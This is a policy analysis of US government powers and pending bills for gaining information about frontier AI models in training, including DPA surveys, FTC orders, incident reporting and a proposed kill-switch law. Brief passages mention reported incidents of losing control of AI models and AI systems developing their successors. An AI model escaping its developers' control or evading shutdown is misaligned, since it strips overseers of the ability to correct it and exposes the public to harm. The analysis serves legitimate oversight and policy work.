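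In February 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. Lawfare explains that Biden relied on Title VII, which contains the power to gather information, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, the act's main power to compel, which lets the government make companies accept and prioritize its contracts. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) observes that Biden's precedent "cuts both ways" for Anthropic. The precedent makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA has nothing to do with AI, but it is a precedent only for gathering information.

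A new order could therefore revive the survey almost at once. The clause against licensing in the June 2026 executive order would not prevent this, because it does not affect other laws. Quarterly reporting would take longer because the DPA normally requires at least 30 days of public comment on a regulation, although officials can issue a temporary one sooner in urgent circumstances. The larger obstacle is political, since the administration would have to bring back something it repealed on its first day.

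### Renewed until 11 December 2026

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 is one of the parts that can expire, because the U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* does not list it among the few permanent ones.

The Defense Production Act lapsed on 30 September 2025. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense authorization act then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, February 2026 update).

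The latest extension, in a stopgap spending law, almost certainly moved the DPA's expiry date to 11 December 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) contains that date, and the version of the law in the Congressional Record's *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027* has a division for such extensions, as the committee's text did. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and the president signed it on 2 September (GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Rosenberg's *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding* (2026) reports that lawmakers were discussing another stopgap in late November. It would probably extend the DPA again.

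A lapse of the DPA might not end the power to demand information. Section 705 gives the president that power while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter", which would be until December 2028. But the expiry clause does not exempt section 705, and any demand must still serve the administration of the DPA. After a lapse, officials could plausibly ask about contracts they had made under the act, but a new survey of AI developers would be much harder to defend.

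Another law, the U.S. Code's *Data collection authority of President*, gives the president nearly identical powers with no expiry date. The president can use them only to administer certain chapters of defense industrial law, and the law's definition of national defense leaves out homeland security and critical infrastructure, which the DPA's definition includes. The law might support questions about models the Pentagon buys, but probably not a survey of every large training run.

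A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the law to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing a section 705 demand from $10,000 to $100,000. It would narrow the president's Title I powers but leave section 705 broad, apart from a ban on using it to collect sensitive personal data. It would also create a subcommittee on emerging technology, including AI. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

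### Emergency powers and cloud customers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies after the president declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The president can then require anyone to keep records and provide complete information under oath about transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Willful violations carry up to 20 years in prison.

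A US developer training a model on its own chips in Texas usually makes no such transaction. Foreign funds own shares in several US developers, and government lawyers might argue that this is enough of a foreign interest, but it would be a weak basis for demanding a FLOP count.

The power is much better suited to foreign customers of American cloud companies. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered Commerce to write rules making cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities. Biden's 2023 order told Commerce to also require reports on those customers' large training runs. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule with both requirements. It would have given providers 15 days to report a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model usable in cyberattacks. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule. The repeal of Biden's order removed the instruction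 to require training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in place.

Foreign customers may respond to the rule by moving to providers in other countries, but those providers would still need chips, and the best ones are American designs under export control. The rule would also cover developers that BIS might have to exempt from a section 705 survey because they have no physical presence in the United States. Officials would learn a lot about Chinese companies that rent American chips, but almost nothing about the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

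### Chip export records

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can require a license to send advanced AI chips abroad. Applications name the buyer, the destination, the type of chip and the quantity, and exporters must keep their records for five years. An official can use the quantity to estimate the most training computation the chips could perform in a given time. For example, 20,000 chips like those in the earlier calculation would take about 165 days to reach 10^26 operations.

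The government can easily obtain export license records because BIS already has them, and BIS receives them before anyone has installed the chips. The records indicate what a site could train but not what its owner is training. A sale within the United States needs no export license, so the records cover American developers only when they build data centers abroad.

Smuggling and loopholes also leave gaps in the records. In November 2026, Commerce released an interim final rule, which usually takes effect before public comment, to close a loophole in its chip controls. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Tighter controls should make the records more complete, but they will still cover only foreign buyers. To learn about chips in Texas, BIS could use a section 705 survey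 to ask Nvidia who its largest domestic customers are.

### Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, can use section 6(b) of the FTC Act to order companies to answer written questions about their business, conduct, practices and management. The commissioners vote on each set of orders and do not have to suspect anyone of breaking the law.

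The FTC has used this power on AI companies twice. In January 2024 it sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about investments and partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers, and gave them 45 days to respond. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about chatbots that act as companions. Each set of orders went to fewer than ten companies, so the FTC could avoid the paperwork clearance. Neither study was about the danger of models in training, though the first asked about computing resources.

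The wording of section 6(b) does not exclude unreleased models. But the FTC has no experts on weapons or the theft of model weights, and a company could argue that questions about these subjects are unrelated to competition or consumers. The FTC could answer that customers rely on developers' public promises about safety and security, and that it needs the facts to judge whether those promises are true. That would justify asking how a company protects an unreleased model if the company has advertised its protections, but it would be a poor reason to ask for a FLOP count.

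The FTC cannot publish trade secrets, but it can share confidential files with law enforcement agencies that agree to keep them confidential. Daily fines for failing to respond to the FTC start only 30 days after a notice of default.

### Reports of cyber incidents

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require certain companies to report serious incidents to CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later delayed the final version until May 2026. The proposal covered large companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably cover the leading AI developers.

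Unlike California's law, the proposal could cover the theft of a model's weights during training even if nobody was hurt, because its reportable incidents included a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems. If CISA believes a company has failed to report an incident, it can request information and then issue a subpoena if the company does not answer adequately within 72 hours.

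The duty applies only after an incident, so the government would learn nothing from it about a training run without one, and a company can't report a theft it hasn't noticed. Developers may also argue that they are not critical infrastructure, though this gets harder to maintain each year because their models now help defend hospitals, banks and military networks.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they voluntarily share information about threats. The Senate committee's text extended it to 11 December 2026, the same date as the DPA.

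### Securities filings

Publicly traded companies must disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Since 2023 they have also had to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, unless the attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

Securities disclosure rules apply to Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, but generally not to a private company until it sells shares to the public. Even then, a filing would give total spending on computing and a list of risks, and would rarely mention a particular training run. Officials would see the filing at the same time as investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a company to explain its filings, but its job is to protect investors, few of whom need to know details such as who has access to a model's checkpoints.

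### Congressional subpoenas

A congressional committee can subpoena documents and witnesses on any subject on which Congress could legislate, a power the Supreme Court upheld in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). Several frontier AI bills are pending, so a committee could easily show that it needed information about models in training.

No congressional committee is known to have subpoenaed a developer about a training run. The House letter to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in was only a request, but the majority could follow such a letter with a subpoena within days if it wanted to.

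Enforcing a congressional subpoena is much slower than issuing one. The full House or Senate can hold a company's executive in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil lawsuit can take months or years. Companies also have reason to fear leaks, because they cannot legally withhold trade secrets from Congress, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they reveal in official proceedings. A committee can reduce that risk by reading documents at the company's office or taking testimony in private, and most companies would probably accept those terms rather than fight in public.

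### The powers compared

| Power | Can it reach a US model in training? | Speed | Secrecy | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA section 705 | Yes | Weeks, or months if the company fights | Strong | Low for one survey, moderate for quarterly reports |
| Emergency powers | Rarely, without a foreign customer | Months for a new rule | Depends on the rule | High against a US developer |
| Chip export records | Only if the chips go abroad | Immediate, for records BIS holds | Strong | Low |
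| FTC orders | Yes, with a link to consumers or competition | 45 days in the 2024 case | Strong, with some sharing | Moderate |
| Cyber incident reports | Only after an incident | 72 hours, with a final rule in force | Strong | Moderate, over who must report |
| Securities filings | Barely | Quarterly, or four business days for a material incident | None | Low |
| Congressional subpoena | Yes | Days to issue, months or years to enforce | Weak | Low |

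### Thirty days to get the facts

Suppose that on Monday 7 December 2026, a Commerce official hears that a company began a training run in Texas on 1 December, using 100,000 chips. The official wants details of the run by 6 January. At the rate calculated earlier for a cluster of that size, the run would pass 10^26 operations on about 3 January.

The official should first call the company, which may answer voluntarily. CAISI's staff may have a contact there and may already know something. Export records will not help, because the chips never left the country.

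If the company declines, BIS can turn to section 705. Its lawyers write down the scope and purpose of the inquiry, check what other agencies know, and send a short set of questions on 10 December, with answers due on 24 December. The questions cover the planned size of the run, the operations used so far, the location, the security measures and the names of everyone with access to the weights. BIS would do better to send the same questions to several leading developers, since questioning only one looks more like an investigation than an industry study.

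The company will probably ask for more time. A full two-week extension would end on 7 January, a day too late, so BIS might extend the deadline only to 4 January. If Congress let the DPA lapse on 11 December, the company could argue that the demand had lapsed too, and BIS would have to rely on the two-year clause.

If the company refused to answer at all, BIS could issue a subpoena on 5 January and then go to court. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations would finish on about 10 March, possibly before a judge ruled. FTC orders would be no quicker. Even if the commissioners voted on 7 December, a 45-day deadline would fall on 21 January.

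If the company cooperates, the official would have written answers certified by a company officer by 4 January. That would leave time to ask the Pentagon's security staff whether the weights are protected well enough. Section 705 might also let the official send someone to inspect the building.

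## Bills that would restore or extend reporting

A survey under section 705 would give the Commerce Department one set of answers, and only while the Defense Production Act is in force. Congress could permanently require regular reporting. As of early December 2026, it has three serious proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a House discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a new regulator in the department. They differ most in how early that regulator would learn about a model, and none is known to require notice before a training run starts.

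### The FRONTIER Act

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the first version on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text sets out the reporting duties in detail, though the revision may have changed some of them.

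The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorts developers by their finances over the previous three years. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

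| What Commerce would get | From whom | When it arrives | When the duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model, with its risk assessments | Every frontier developer | By the day outsiders can use the model | On enactment |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that one has occurred | Once Commerce sets up a channel, due within 180 days |
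| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | Once Commerce sets up a channel, due within 180 days |
| Registration | Large developers | Before they develop or operate a frontier model, then yearly | A year after enactment |
| Outside assessment of safety practices | Very large developers | At least every six months | A year after Commerce licenses a suitable assessor |

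Registration comes closest to a duty at the training stage, because a large developer could not develop a frontier model without it. But the developer would have to provide only its names, offices, owners and contacts, and nothing about its models.

The summaries on internal use resemble California's, except that a federal official would receive them and the penalties would be much heavier. Each day of delay would count as a new violation, with a fine of up to $1 million, so a summary 90 days late could bring fines of up to $90 million. Even so, $1 million is only about 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure each day in the third quarter of 2026.

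Commerce would probably learn most from the outside assessments. A very large developer would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The assessor would cover internal use, note any limits on what it could see, and alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. METR's staff at Anthropic have no known duty of this kind. The weak point is that the bill shields assessors from nearly all lawsuits, so the main penalty for careless work would be losing their license.

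The bill also defines an incident more broadly than California does. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified if the models passed the compute threshold. However, the bill does not define "loss of control". The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different proposal, points out that officials still have no settled definition of a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a law requiring reports of them.

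Someone also has to read the reports, but the July bill creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security mostly by defining the title and having the Secretary fill the position. This is the main complaint in a forum post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. According to Hashim and colleagues, a developer would need the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations would evaluate the model. They think this would formalize what the Trump administration already does by request. A company that refused to provide information could not sell the model. How much the government would learn depends on how the bill defines an advanced model and whether a company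 needs approval to use one in-house.

The SAFE AI Act comes from Representatives Don Beyer (D-VA), Sara Jacobs (D-CA) and Celeste Maloy (R-UT). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release.

The draft would also let CAISI require developers to set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. CAISI would need to know how much computation a company was using to enforce such a limit, so this power might bring back much of what Commerce asked about in 2024, even if the draft does not list FLOP counts.

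*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also outlines incident reporting and civil penalties, but gives no compute threshold or fine amount. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, the evaluators would arrive around 1 September 2028.

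### What each would reveal about one model

The company from the earlier example trains a model from 1 January to 1 April, lets its staff use it from 15 April and gives it to trusted partners on 1 July. In this example, the training run passes 10^26 operations, every rule is fully in force, and the company files its summaries on the last day of each quarter.

| Rule | First news of the model | Date |
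|---|---|---|
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Notice of a planned training run | 15 October of the previous year, if the company had planned the run by then |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Tests by government evaluators before staff use it | By 15 April |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access for up to 30 days | 1 June at the earliest |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Summary of risks from internal use | 30 June |
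| MONITOR Act | Request for approval | Some time before release |

The 2024 proposal would have produced notice six months before any of the others, but that notice would not have covered what the model could do. Under the SAFE AI draft, the evaluators might in practice hear about the run in January, since they would work in the same offices as the people training the model. The FRONTIER date is the least certain because the summary has to describe risks from internal use but need not name each model, and an outside assessor could know about the model for months before the assessor's next report was due.

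Suppose the company decides in May to keep the model for its own engineers. A rule that begins at release would then not cover the model, however dangerous it was, just as it would not cover OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face break-in. Only the FRONTIER summaries and the SAFE AI tests would still apply. A company that found a release requirement slow or embarrassing would also have another reason to keep its best models in-house.

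### Disclosure of AI research, and a shutdown power

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a narrower requirement that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta reports that the proposal aims to give the federal government a closer look at this practice while the White House task force under Jay Clayton works out its relationship with developers. The framework is not binding unless Congress or the task force adopts it.

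The idea fills a gap, because a test of a finished model shows what it can do but not whether it wrote most of its successor's training code. The facts that Charnock and colleagues list would help, especially if companies reported them every month or quarter, because a single figure reveals little about whether the pace is rising. Companies would probably resist, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment suggest.

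The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). That power would apply to systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", and the sponsors cited the Hugging Face break-in (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*).

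To use that power, an official would have to know that the model existed, which company ran it, where its copies were running and that something had gone wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the administration reportedly learned of OpenAI's role only after the attack was over, too late for a shutdown order to help. The bill depends on information that no current federal law gives officials, and it would work much better alongside a strict incident-reporting rule like the one in the July FRONTIER Act.

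### Triggers other than computation

The July FRONTIER Act uses the same compute threshold as Biden's order, so it would not cover most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency when reviewing the threshold. Those gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only allows the Under Secretary to raise it.

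Congress could base coverage on spending instead of compute. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes a supporter who praises the bill for tying coverage to large investments in AI research, which spares smaller companies. The July text, however, requires developers to meet both a spending test and a compute test. If Congress used spending alone, an efficient developer could not avoid coverage by training with less compute. Anthropic would pass the $10 billion mark in about a year even if only a third of its computing bill went to development. But a spending test would only identify the companies covered, and Congress would still need to specify which models they must report.

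Congress could require a report when a company's staff first rely on a model for privileged work, such as changing training code. That date is easy to find in the company's records, and it comes before most of the harm that internal use could cause. Another option is to require a report when tests show that a checkpoint beats the company's best public model at hacking or AI research. These tests measure the capabilities that officials worry about, but a company could delay the report by delaying the tests.

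The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a House bill, would have CAISI track how much AI systems research and develop later models on their own, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. Such tracking would suit an industry-wide threshold better than a trigger for a single model, because a company cannot easily identify the day its research became automated.

None of these bills would give the government notice before training begins. The simplest way to do so without a fixed threshold might be to require each very large developer to report its five largest planned runs every quarter, whatever their size. This rule would not go out of date as training runs grow. It would miss a model that became dangerous through a small amount of clever post-training, so developers would also have to report a model's first internal use.

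### The case for compulsion and the case against

"No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception," Jacobs said when the outline came out. Supporters think voluntary access fails with the companies officials most need to hear from. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the leading companies' calls for independent monitors but argued that only a law could make every company accept them.

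The record supports this more strongly for incidents than for testing. No developer is known to have refused to give CAISI access to a model. But OpenAI acknowledged losses of control to California after a subpoena, and it had published only some of them.

Opponents' complaint about delay is a much stronger argument against licensing than against reporting, because a company can keep training while it files a quarterly form but earns nothing from a model waiting for approval. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the problem in its comments on a June blueprint for mandatory CAISI tests. That blueprint let developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so enforcing the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Without such a deadline, a short-staffed CAISI would hold up releases. One of these outcomes seems likely unless Congress funds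 more testers.

Leaks are a reasonable concern, particularly with the July FRONTIER Act. It limits access to the internal-use summaries to officials who need them, but lets any state attorney general opt in to receive them. If all 50 did, 51 governments would hold the summaries. Congress could keep most of the benefit by sending states the incident reports and leaving the summaries with Commerce.

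*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner) reports that some in the industry objected to the earlier House draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. Others fear that large companies will write rules that suit them. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Large companies shaping the rules is a more immediate danger than paperwork that overwhelms start-ups, because the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties apply only to companies that have already spent a billion dollars or more.

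The argument about China applies best to the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, which could slow American developers while Chinese ones carried on. Reporting a training run barely slows developers. A report could help a rival only if it leaked, and the European Commission should already be getting similar notices.

### Where the bills stand after the midterms

- **FRONTIER Act:** LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports. Trahan's revision has no formal Republican co-leader, though she says she is still talking to Obernolte.
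- **MONITOR Act:** Schiff introduced it in the Senate in the first week of December.
- **SAFE AI Act:** It is a discussion draft that its sponsors have not yet formally introduced.
- **AI Kill Switch Act:** Lieu and Moran introduced it in July, and the House has not passed it.

Congress was moving slowly on AI bills even before the election. Committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a Senate vote on any of three other AI bills (*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

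Any bill that Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 expires, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats take control that month. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. She published her own six principles for frontier AI in October, in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

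The new majority makes hearings and committee votes much more likely. It does less to help bills become law, since most need 60 votes in the Senate and the president can veto them. The three December proposals would leave stronger state laws in place, which Democrats wanted. Obernolte has long argued for overriding state AI laws, as the Institute for Law & AI notes, so that change may have lost the FRONTIER Act its most important Republican supporter.

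Committees can issue subpoenas without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. From January, Democratic chairs could ask OpenAI for its full list of incidents or Anthropic for an account of its unreleased models, well before any of these bills took effect.
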